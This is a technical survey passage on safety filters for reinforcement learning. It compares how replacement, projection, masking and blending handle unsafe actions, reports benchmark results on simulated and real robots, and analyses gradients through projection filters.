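Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of caution on a problem with a known solution. A point moves along a line and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre. It can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1. Its reward increases as it approaches targets at +2 and −2, both out of bounds, so the best safe behaviour is to move to one of the limits and stop there. They trained PPO behind three different filters:

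| Controller | Return | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Known optimal controller, no learning | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO with an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO with a cautious barrier filter (α = 0.5) | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO with a lax barrier filter (α = 3) | −187.46 | 0% |

Both barrier filters use a simplified model in which speed can change instantly. Such a filter usually caps the speed at α times the distance to the limit. At a distance of 0.5, the point can travel at a speed of 1 and still stop in time. The cautious filter would allow only 0.25 there, and the lax one would allow 1.5, which is too fast to stop in time.

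With the cautious filter, the return varied by only about 0.01, so PPO had probably learned all it could. The remaining gap of 22 points, about 10%, is due to the filter. The run with the exact filter is a more direct test of the theorem than most because the optimum is known. PPO came within 0.03 points of that optimum.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. They used one vehicle, a small car with two driven wheels, on the goal and circling tasks described in the first section. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circling task.

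Both of their filters use a fallback policy and a safety value that neural networks learned beforehand. The value-based filter switches to the fallback when the safety value falls too low. The rollout-based filter, which is the backup filter mentioned earlier, here simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and treats an almost stationary car as safe.

They compared these with two methods that had no filter. One was SAC, with each episode ending at the first violation so that the agent lost its future rewards. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost of violations within a budget. They published the results as curves, which give this order:

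| Method | Violations, goal task | Final return, goal task | Violations, circling task | Final return, circling task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | none | at least equal to SAC | none | highest |
| Value-based filter | some, fewer than SAC | about the same as rollout-based | some, fewer than CPO | similar to SAC |
| SAC | second most | slightly lower or equal | most | similar to value-based |
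| CPO | most | much lower | second most | almost none |

Given more time, CPO caught up with the other methods on the goal task. On the circling task, it caught up with SAC but never matched the rollout-based filter.

The comparison with CPO is weak evidence about filtering because CPO differs from SAC in many ways, including network size (64 units per layer against SAC's 256). Comparing SAC with and without a filter is fairer, and there is no sign in those results that filtering lowered the final return. But nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, so the experiment can't confirm that any policy reached it. On the circling task, training with the value-based filter ended with a clearly lower return than training with the rollout-based one, so at least the value-based run fell short of the best safe return.

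The car is also unusually easy to keep safe, because the pillars and walls never moved and the car is safe whenever it stands still, whereas an aircraft has no such state. The count of zero violations covers only the policy's training. It excludes the fallback's earlier training, which took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the policy's training on the goal task and 13 times as many as on the circling task. Engineers can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same vehicle and obstacles, so they would not have to repeat that training for each one. The value-based filter also needed its threshold tuned for each task, by comparing returns and violations across a range of settings.

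### A filter that learns alongside the policy

In *FAITH*, the filter and the policy learn together, so the filter changes during training. Its safety critic Q(s, a) applies the reachability rule from the first section to individual actions, with harm in place of margin. If h(s) is the harm in the present state, positive when the agent violates a limit, the critic learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

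An action is safe if Q is zero or less. Finding the nearest safe action at every step would be slow for a robot with many joints, so a second network learns to output the correction directly. Its training minimises

‖executed − proposed‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, executed) + δ).

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises predicted harm, with δ as a safety margin. The filter starts out permissive, passing almost every action unchanged, and tightens during training as λ is raised and avoiding harm gradually outweighs everything else. This is acceptable in a simulator, where early accidents have no real consequences, but it means the theorem's claim of safe learning no longer holds.

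The same formula covers states in which no action is safe, where a projection filter would have no safe action to move to. In those states the penalty is active for every action, and with a large λ the network outputs something close to the least harmful one.

Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to a perfect version of their filter and state that it is no guarantee for the learned one. Their experiments suggest how much the broken assumptions matter. They trained several variants on the point-on-a-line problem and on a circling task for a simulated car:

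| Variant | Return, point | Safe runs, point | Return, car | Safe runs, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% | 19.20 | 100% |
| New policy trained behind the finished filter | −221.09 | 99.98% | 18.46 | 100% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% | 8.96 | 98.44% |
| Maximum λ doubled | −221.42 | 100% | 17.92 | 100% |
| Maximum λ cut to a quarter | −208.23 | 0.01% | 18.98 | 95.31% |

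A policy trained from the start with the final filter, held fixed, did no better than one whose filter changed during training. With only three seeds, the comparison could have missed a small effect, but there is no sign that the changes did lasting harm, perhaps because the filter stays fixed during each policy update. The policy that had not learned to work with the filter lost more than half its return on the car task.

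The learned filter itself reduced final performance only slightly. On the point problem, FAITH finished about 0.6% below PPO with the exact filter. The reported figures slightly overstate safety, because the researchers evaluated the safest of three late checkpoints from each run.

Another test of FAITH used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering a protected area. Without a filter, it succeeded in 80.37% of runs and earned a return of 2,428. FAITH raised the success rate to 99.95% and kept 97% of the return. A strict barrier filter was equally safe but earned a return of only 2,094. A more permissive setting of the same barrier filter came close to FAITH, with a 99.71% success rate and a return of 2,362. The barrier filters corrected a policy that had trained without them, so part of FAITH's advantage may come from the training rather than from a better filter.

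When the researchers pushed the humanoid at the start of each run, FAITH was safe in 85.45% of runs, slightly more than the best barrier filter's 84.52%. But its return was 80, compared with the barrier filter's 115.5, because the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. The experiment didn't count falling as a violation.

### Filters that widen as knowledge improves

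On real hardware, a filter usually has to start cautious and become more permissive as data accumulate. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a simple rule for adding states to the safe set. Suppose a safety measure g must stay at or above a threshold h, and g can change by at most L per unit of distance between states. If the data guarantee that g is at least l at a known state s′, the filter can add a new state s when

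l − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h.

With l = 1.0, L = 2 and h = 0.4, it can add every state within a distance of 0.3. This radius grows as new measurements raise l. The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout if the initial set is safe and L is correct.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to propose a larger safe set, which the filter adopts only after fresh data confirm it. If the same data were used for both steps, a lucky run of observations could lead to an unsafe expansion and also appear to confirm it.

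A filter that is too cautious can also block the experience it needs to become less cautious. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on five small simulated tasks. Their agent was given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The filter, called a shield, estimated a range for each probability and, by default, used the worst case within it. If an action's estimated risk was between 10% and 30% and the limit was 20%, the shield blocked the action. It therefore blocked actions it had too little data to judge as well as those known to be dangerous.

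Their solution was to let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explored at random, which gave up some safety in exchange for information. When they restricted random exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes on two of the tasks.

They recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes. On three tasks, the reward dropped after an update, because the agent "effectively experiences a different environment", then recovered as the policy adapted. Changing the interval had large and inconsistent effects. Each cell gives the final reward and the chance of an unsafe episode:

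| Episodes between updates | Avoiding a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Orbiting a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 500 | −10.46, 11.0% | 84.78, 4.1% | 2.95, 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

On the gravity task, a shield built from the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 with a 4.5% chance of an unsafe episode. Under the adaptive shield with its default interval, the agent finished training with less than half that reward at almost the same risk, so the shield's early caution was still lowering the agent's reward.

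Eisele and colleagues train both the filter and the policy from scratch in each round, so the filter never changes while a policy is learning. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict how the system moves, and the filter keeps the system away from both failures and regions where the networks' predictions differ. New data from each round shrink these uncertain regions, so the next filter can permit more. Retraining in every round adds computing time.

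The experiments used ten seeds on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, far from the initial data. The return rose from round to round as the permitted region grew, with at most one failure per seed. Without the term that rewards the filter for being permissive, the filter still worked well but the return was lower.

The method did less well on the second task, controlling a walking robot with 17 state variables. It had at least 100 times fewer failures than the alternatives, but its return soon levelled off below that of a similar method with no safety mechanism. Eisele and colleagues suspect that the permitted region grows too slowly when there are many variables.

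In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter that loosens during training can eventually stop reducing performance. Their agent has a cautious fallback policy and a limit on the total safety cost of each run. At every step, the filter adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took its proposed action and then switched to the fallback. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback takes over. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the system behaves, which shrinks as the agent learns, so the fallback intervenes less often.

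The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states it is uncertain about. Without the bonus, it might settle for the best policy the filter currently allows and never collect the data that would allow a better one.

They show that regret, the total return lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy, grows no faster than Γ^(7/2) · √N, up to a constant. Here Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the system. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on average loss per episode. Unlike Oh and colleagues' theorem, this result limits how much return the agent loses during training. But it relies on a fallback that is safe from the start, known limits on how sharply the system can respond, and reliable estimates of uncertainty. It also limits only the expected cost of violations, so individual failures can still occur.

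Wendl and colleagues tried the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the method roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and stayed within its safety budget throughout training.

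## Choosing what the filter does with an unsafe action

When a filter rejects an action, it has to execute a different one. According to Oh and colleagues' theorem, any safe substitute leaves the best policy unchanged, so the choice matters mainly for learning. It determines which actions enter the training data. It also determines the agent's next state, where the filter may have to intervene again.

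### Replacement, projection and masking

Let A(s) again be the safe action set in state s. Replacement follows the rule

executed action = a if a is in A(s), and ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ(s) is a safe action that ignores the proposal. It can come from a fallback controller, or the filter can draw it at random from A(s). A fallback controller works even if nobody can describe the rest of A(s), whereas random replacement needs a filter that can sample from the whole set.

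Some designs fall between these two. Krasowski and colleagues describe one from 2018 in which the agent ranks several actions and the filter executes the highest-ranked safe one. In another, from 2021, the filter checks random actions close to the rejected one, executes the nearest that passes, and uses the fallback only if none passes.

The rule for projection is

executed action = the b in A(s) with the smallest distance ‖a − b‖.

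If A(s) is convex, it contains exactly one action closest to the unsafe one, which is one reason *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* assumes convexity. Projection often makes no sense for discrete actions. For example, "brake" is no closer to "turn left" than to "turn right".

For discrete actions, masking sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others:

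π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / [sum of π(b | s) over all b in A(s)] for every safe a.

Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 50%, coasts with probability 30% and brakes with probability 20%. If accelerating is unsafe, the masked policy coasts with probability 60% and brakes with probability 40%.

Deep Q-networks (DQN), an algorithm that learns a value for each discrete action, needs the mask in three places. It must choose only among safe actions, both when it explores and when it picks the best action, and it must update its critic using the highest value among the safe actions in the next state. Without the mask in the update, the critic's estimates could include value from future actions that the agent can never take.

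For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's full range A with the formula

executed action = min A(s) + (a − min A) · [max A(s) − min A(s)] / [max A − min A].

The formula applies to each dimension of the action separately, so the safe set must be a box aligned with the axes. The paper also requires the box to have the same centre as the full range, although in one dimension the formula works for any interval.

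### The same policy behind four filters

In the earlier example, the car is moving at 6 m/s with 4 metres to the wall. It can choose any acceleration from −5 to +5 m/s², but only those from −5 to about −1.6 m/s² are safe. If, early in training, its policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, about 73% of the proposals are unsafe.

| Method | Executed if the policy proposes +1 | Executed if it proposes −3 | Average executed | Distribution of executed actions |
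|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback (full braking) | −5 | −3 | −4.2 | 73% at exactly −5 |
| Random safe action | anything from −5 to −1.6 | −3 | −3.0 | 73% spread evenly over the safe range |
| Projection | −1.6 | −3 | −1.8 | 73% at exactly −1.6 |
| Masking | −3.0 | −4.3 | −3.6 | a bell curve with standard deviation 0.34 |

With the same policy, the car brakes more than twice as hard on average under the fallback as under projection, so the return early in training depends heavily on the filter.

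Masking squeezes a range of 10 into one of 3.4, so the executed actions vary about a third as widely as the policy's proposals. Different proposals still lead to different executed actions, so the critic doesn't have the flatness that action aliasing causes under projection.

The choice of method also affects how often the filter must intervene at the next step. Projection brakes the car at −1.6 m/s², which after a tenth of a second puts it exactly at the edge of the safe set, where full braking is the only safe action. If the car brakes fully instead, its next safe range is −5 to about −1.3 m/s², slightly wider than before. With the same distribution of proposed actions, the filter would have to intervene again almost every time after projection, but only about 62% of the time after full braking.

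In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, projection to the boundary often left a small safe action set for the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly made it very small. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the safe set, and the agent could learn that distance.

### The first comparison of all three

Krasowski and colleagues ran the first benchmark that included replacement, projection and masking. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor hovering at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it in a vertical plane. They trained with TD3, SAC, DQN and both the continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO, repeating every run with ten random seeds. All the filters used the same precomputed set of safe states, so the comparison isolates how they handled unsafe actions.

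Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned the highest reward on average, and the replacement filter intervened much less often than the projection filter. Masking also appeared to depend more on its filter than replacement did. Masking has no separate interventions to count, so the researchers used the size of the safe action set to measure this instead.

The pendulum task was too easy to separate the methods clearly, but the quadrotor results show larger differences. Each cell gives the average reward after training (closer to zero is better) and the intervention rate. These runs used no correction penalty and recorded the proposed action.

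| Algorithm | Random safe action | Fallback controller | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39, 23% | −0.27, 27% | −0.31, 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13, 2% | −0.34, 41% | −0.34, 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19, 12% | −0.26, 5% | −0.25, 26% |
| DQN | −0.05, 0% | −0.07, 10% | −0.09, 12% |
| SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.21, 17% | −0.20, 52% |
| Average reward | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

The advantage is specific to random replacement. A fallback controller did about as well as projection, although adding a correction penalty raised the fallback controller's average to about −0.19. With continuous PPO, random replacement did worse than projection despite intervening half as often, but results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

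Masking was the best method with TD3, at −0.16, and the worst with continuous PPO, at −0.43. It was also the worst with DQN, which is surprising because masks suit discrete actions well. The DQN result varied widely, with a standard deviation as large as its average.

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection because it intervened more often than replacement, was harder to implement, and needed a fallback for cases where small numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution. They make an exception for engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

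Their survey describes other studies from the period, which don't consistently favor one method. In an energy management study, a fallback controller outperformed random safe actions. In a cruise control study, masking converged slightly faster than projection. In a driving study, a masked agent reached its goal less often than one with a projection filter, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

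Later results have been more favourable to projection, including those from the TD3 experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents masks as the typical tool for discrete actions and projection as the typical one for continuous actions. The benchmark covers two stabilisation tasks where the agent mostly has to stay near one safe point, so it is weak evidence about tasks where the best action lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

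### Switching late or correcting early

A filter can wait until the last safe moment and then take over completely, or it can start earlier and make small corrections. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these approaches in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups.

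One task was to balance a pendulum. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another one, in two or three dimensions. It started at rest 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell with distance:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 · distance.

At 100 metres, the spacecraft could therefore move at about 0.41 m/s.

The researchers tested four types of filter on the docking tasks. Two switched to a backup controller at the last moment, a design called simplex. The other two used barrier conditions to make the smallest sufficient correction, which is a form of projection. Each design had an explicit version, with a formula for the safe set, and an implicit version, which simulated the backup controller. The researchers used only the implicit switching filter on the pendulum.

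Hamilton and colleagues concluded that explicit switching filters were best for training. PPO agents trained with switching filters needed fewer samples to reach a high return. Agents trained with early-correcting filters started to dock successfully sooner, but took longer to reach the same return. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference in return to the variety of the data. A filter that waits to intervene leaves more of the exploration to the agent, which then collects more distinct samples and learns a better critic. A filter that keeps steering the agent away from the boundary produces more near-duplicate samples.

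This conclusion comes from agents trained with a correction penalty and then tested without the filter. The results with the filter on look different. For PPO behind the two explicit filters, they were:

| Task | Correction penalty | Successful dockings, late switching | Successful dockings, early correction | Interventions per episode, late switching | Interventions per episode, early correction |
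|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | no | 85.3% | 95.7% | 242 | 288 |
| 2D | yes | 88.2% | 93.3% | 1 | 199 |
| 3D | no | 59.8% | 67.6% | 149 | 296 |
| 3D | yes | 93.6% | 88.6% | 0 | 65 |

Early correction gave more successful dockings in three of the four cases. Late switching earned a higher return in the 2D task with a penalty, 2.08 against 1.83, but about 0.2 of that difference comes from the 0.001 deducted for each intervention. On this evidence, an engineer who plans to keep the filter on has little reason to prefer late switching.

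In the three-dimensional docking task, the implicit early-correcting filter intervened on almost every step, and agents trained with it docked in only 2.9% of episodes. The filter itself seems to be the problem, because it also impaired policies trained without it. Those trained with a penalty for breaking the limits docked in 79.6% of episodes without the filter and 3.4% with it switched on.

The study also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the choice of action, because the late filters used a backup controller and the early ones used the nearest safe action. It doesn't show whether the same ranking holds for SAC, which rarely learned to dock with any filter. The researchers say the reward was designed with PPO in mind.

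Cao and colleagues later varied when a single switching filter took over by changing its safety margin. A larger margin made the agent more conservative, and a smaller one allowed bolder exploration but more violations. This fits the idea that late switching leaves more room to explore, but it also shows that late switching can lead to more violations when the backup is imperfect.

### Blending the proposal with a safe action

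Cao and colleagues' own method, AutoSafe (June 2026), replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. At every step it executes a weighted average of the proposed action and the action of a fallback controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · fallback action.

The weight λ depends on the state. It is 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the boundary.

Blending preserves a gradient because a small change in the proposal changes the executed action by 1 − λ times as much. If λ is 0.25, the policy still receives 75% of the critic's gradient. With a hard switch, it receives the full gradient until the filter intervenes and none afterwards. Blending also loses the gradient completely at λ = 1, but before then the policy receives a warning signal that strengthens as it approaches the boundary.

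Blending also reduces exploration near danger. If the policy's proposals follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the executed actions have mean (1 − λ)μ + λ · fallback and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. For example, a car might propose accelerations with a mean of +1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². With a fallback of −5 m/s² and λ = 0.5, the executed accelerations have a mean of −2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s².

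#### How much to blend

Cao and colleagues start from a limit on the probability of an unsafe action. Let m be the average safety margin of the proposals, d its standard deviation and M the margin of the fallback action. If the margin changes linearly between proposal and fallback, the blended action has an average margin of (1 − λ)m + λM, with a standard deviation of (1 − λ)d. To keep the risk below the limit, the average has to be at least β standard deviations above zero, where β is about 1.64 for a 5% risk and a normal distribution. The smallest weight that achieves this is

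λ = (βd − m) / (M − m + βd),

or zero if the proposals are already safe enough. For m = −0.1, d = 0.1 and M = 0.3, the weight is about 0.47.

Estimating these quantities during training can be unreliable, so AutoSafe uses a simpler curve with the same general shape:

λ = (e^(p(1 − x)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

Here x is the safety margin, scaled to 1 in clearly safe states and 0 at the boundary, and p sets how late the blending starts. At x = 0.5, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 and only 0.08 for p = 5. At x = 0.1, it is 0.85 for p = 1 and 0.60 for p = 5. The agent learns p together with its policy. AutoSafe still makes a hard switch, setting λ to 1, if the monitor detects an imminent violation.

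#### Results

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe with SAC on four simulated tasks, using five random seeds. They compared it with SAC alone, a switching filter and a barrier filter. Each cell gives the average return and the number of violations:

| Task | SAC alone | Switching filter | Barrier filter | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 478.6, 74.4 | 384.5, 0 | 448.2, 43.8 | 477.7, 0 |
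| Controlling blood glucose | −155.0, 24.4 | −124.0, 0 | −143.4, 13.4 | −131.2, 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 0.6, 2,437 | 17.5, 50 | 132.4, 877 | 740.8, 0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over rough ground | 601.5, 1,896 | 1,880.5, 0.2 | 12.9, 17,502 | 2,015.2, 0 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest evidence for blending. The switching filter did slightly better than blending at controlling glucose, and the difference between them on the walking robot was well within the variation between runs. The barrier filter allowed many violations on every task, so its barrier can't have been valid for these systems. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about a projection filter that works.

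Another test varied how much the task conflicted with the filter. The fallback controller always pushed the cart towards the centre of its track, while the task rewarded positions 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With a hard switch and the two more distant targets, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's error rose sharply. With blending, the agent gradually relied less on the fallback. It learned a higher value of p when the conflict was greater, which delayed the blending until closer to the boundary.

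Blending alone doesn't make an agent safe. AdaLam, an older method, also mixes the policy with a safe controller, but it adjusts the weight only to improve task performance and has no hard switch. It averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor task.

Early intervention is not necessarily bad for learning. AutoSafe intervenes early, and Hamilton and colleagues' explanation implies that this should hurt learning, because early intervention and reduced noise both make the data less varied. AutoSafe may differ because its policy update passes through the blend, so the policy learns how its proposals affect the executed action. The agent can also learn to delay the blending, whereas Hamilton and colleagues' filters kept the same rules throughout.

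However, blending can make some safe actions impossible to execute. With λ = 0.5 and a fallback of −5 m/s², a car that can propose anything from −5 to +5 m/s² can execute only −5 to 0 m/s². If the best policy needs to accelerate in that state, blending lowers return, as an overly cautious filter does. A higher p reduces this loss.

Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart-pole with AutoSafe in three runs. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, controlled the cart 50 times a second, while a separate workstation updated the policy. The agent improved without leaving the safe region and relied less on the fallback over time. The method doesn't solve an optimisation problem while running, and training took about as long as with SAC alone. It needs a fallback controller and a measure of the safety margin, and engineers have to derive both from a model of the system.

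### Better masks for continuous actions

The benchmark's mask could handle only boxes, which often describe a safe action set poorly. On a drone with two rotors, for example, the safe thrust of one rotor depends on the thrust of the other. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced three masks for more general convex sets.

The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the action along this line:

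executed action = c + (distance from c to the edge of the safe set) / (distance from c to the edge of the full range) · (a − c).

It measures both distances in the direction of a. For the car, the centre of the safe range is −3.3. In the direction of acceleration, the safe set extends 1.7 from there and the full range 8.3, so a proposal of +1 becomes

−3.3 + (1.7 / 8.3) · 4.3 ≈ −2.4.

The ray mask maps different proposals to different executed actions, so it avoids action aliasing. It reduces the critic's slope with respect to the proposal, by a factor of about five for this car, but not to zero.

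The generator mask works on zonotopes, which are symmetric convex shapes made by adding up line segments. The policy chooses how far to go along each segment, and the mask adds the results:

executed action = c + Gβ,

where the columns of G are the segments and each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. When there are more segments than action dimensions, several choices of β can lead to the same action, so some aliasing returns.

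The distributional mask is the continuous-action version of the discrete mask. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. Sampling from this distribution requires a random walk within the safe set, and the training update uses an approximation that may have slowed convergence.

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO and ten random seeds. In three tasks, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, or keep a quadrotor stable in two or three dimensions. In the fourth, a two-legged robot had to walk without exceeding a limit on its total power. The safe set made up the following share of the full range, and the methods earned these average returns:

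| Task | Share of actions allowed | PPO alone | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | about 8% | 1.2 | 234.9 | 1,941.8 | 1,443.6 | too slow to test |

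These results differ from those of the earlier benchmark, in which masking did worse than random replacement on average. With better-fitting masks, the two were about equal on both quadrotor tasks, and masking was far better on the others. Stolz and colleagues also found that a box often could not represent the safe set on their 2D quadrotor, so the earlier mask's crude shape probably explains some of its poor results.

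Based on the first three tasks, the paper suggests that masking outperforms replacement when the safe set is a large enough part of the full range of actions. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern, because masking won easily even though only about 8% of actions were allowed. This may be because a random substitute disrupts the robot's coordinated movements, while a mask preserves the direction the policy chose. PPO alone failed on this task because every breach of the power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, it did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost always used forbidden actions.

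On the walking robot, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with PPO alone, 2.7 times with the ray mask and 2.5 times with replacement. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower. The choice between the generator and ray masks may depend on how many segments the safe set has. The robot has six action dimensions, and its safe set needed 36 segments. In preliminary tests with a rougher 12-segment set, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

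In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) have since applied the ray mask to real robot arms, using policies that had already finished training. At each step, their method samples possible arm positions, tests them for collisions in a simulator and builds a convex region that is very likely to be almost free of collisions. The mask then shortens any movement that could leave the region. They chose it over projection because projection sends every unsafe movement to the edge of the region, so the arm would often operate close to a collision. Their method reduced performance less than half as much as the leading alternative did. This suggests that masks can work on complicated machines, but it doesn't show how well an arm would learn with a mask in place during training.

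### Matching the method to the system

For a short list of discrete actions, a mask is usually the natural choice. It is easy to implement, and the policy never samples an action that the filter would reject. The filter has to check every action in every state, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. If there are thousands of actions or each check requires a long simulation, replacement takes less computation because the filter checks the proposed action and needs only one safe alternative.

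For continuous actions, the choice depends mostly on what the engineer knows about safety. An engineer with only a simulator and a controller that can stop the machine safely can use fallback replacement, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of possible actions. If the engineer also has a reliable measure of how close the system is to danger, blending adds little computation and should give the policy a better gradient. Blending is especially attractive when the fallback controller's goal conflicts with the task, as it did on the cart-pole.

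Engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter have good reason to use projection, despite the benchmark's advice. Projection suits tasks where the best safe action is often on the boundary, because aliasing then reduces reward only slightly. The filter should still have a fallback for steps where the optimisation fails, and a small margin inside the boundary may keep one correction from making another necessary.

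Random replacement and continuous masks need a description of the whole safe action set, which can take a lot of computation when the set changes with every state. Stolz and colleagues warn that computing a tight set may take longer than collecting the extra samples PPO would need without it. The computation is easier to justify on a real robot, where samples are slow to collect, or when the set comes with a safety guarantee.

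If the safe set is convex, the ray mask is more general, and the generator mask is faster when a modest number of segments describes the set well. Neither mask can handle a safe set made of separate pieces, such as when a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't go straight. A mask would be limited to one side, chosen in advance, whereas random replacement can still sample from both.

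## Treating the filter as part of the environment or of the policy

With the same filter, a programmer can either leave the learning algorithm unchanged and let it learn the filter's effects from experience, or build the filter into the policy and calculate those effects exactly. With a projection filter and a deterministic policy, exact calculation often makes learning worse unless the programmer also corrects the gradient.

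### Two places for the same filter

When the filter is treated as part of the environment, the agent learns in the filtered environment described earlier. The policy outputs a proposed action, and the critic estimates the value of that proposal. The learning algorithm doesn't change, and it works with any kind of filter, including one that only simulates an emergency stop.

In the policy placement, the filter is the last layer of the policy. In state s, the network proposes an action a, and the filter turns it into the policy's output, u = f(s, a). The critic evaluates only executed actions. To train the critic, the algorithm also needs the action the policy would take in the next state, which it filters too.

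Passing the policy update back through the filter then requires the filter's derivative, which is how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes slightly. A projection filter solves a small optimisation problem, and standard software can differentiate the solution by working out how it must change to keep the equations that hold there true when the proposal changes.

This derivative is useless for a fixed fallback controller because it is zero for every unsafe proposal. AutoSafe, the blending method from the previous section, treats the filter as part of the policy and has a more helpful derivative of 1 − λ.

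### The gradient through a projection

In the environment placement, the policy update keeps its usual form, the policy's slope times the critic's slope, with a critic Q_env that takes the proposal. In the policy placement, the chain rule adds a factor:

∇θ J = average of [ ∇θ π(s) · D · ∇u Q(s, u) ].

D is the filter's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each part of the executed action changes with each part of the proposal. The filter doesn't change safe proposals, so for them D is the identity matrix and has no effect.

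Now suppose a proposal breaks one flat constraint, n·u ≤ c, where n is the outward direction and has length 1. The filter subtracts the excess:

u = a − (n·a − c)·n, and therefore D = I − n·nᵀ.

Multiplying D by n gives n − n = 0. Moving the proposal straight out from the boundary or back towards it does not change the executed action, so no gradient passes in that direction. D leaves the component of the gradient along the boundary unchanged.

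*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) named this the zero-gradient problem. It points out that a limit as simple as requiring nonnegative actions acts on the policy like a rectified linear unit, a common network component that passes no gradient when its input is negative. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the safe set is a zonotope, D lacks full rank at every unsafe proposal where the derivative exists.

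#### An example with two rotors

Suppose a drone's two rotors may produce a total thrust of at most 2, so u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. The outward direction is n = (1, 1)/√2, which gives

D = [ ½, −½ ; −½, ½ ],

with a semicolon between the rows. Let the reward be −(u₁ − 0.8)² − (u₂ − 0.4)², so that the best action is (0.8, 0.4), well inside the safe set. The policy proposes (2, 1), which exceeds the cap by 1, and the filter takes 0.5 from each rotor.

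| Situation | Proposal | Executed action | Critic's slope there | Slope after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, one constraint active | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1.4, −0.2) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| After training | (1.7, 1.3) | (1.2, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Start, with rotor 1 also limited to 1.4 | (2, 1) | (1.4, 0.6) | (−1.2, −0.4) | (0, 0) |

With one active constraint, the policy learns to shift thrust from the first rotor to the second but never to reduce the total. It stops improving at a reward of −0.32, although a reward of 0 is achievable. The critic's gradient is still large at that point, but it lies entirely in the direction that D removes.

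With the second constraint, the filter maps the same proposal to a corner. Small changes to the proposal in any direction do not change the executed action, so D is zero and the policy learns nothing.

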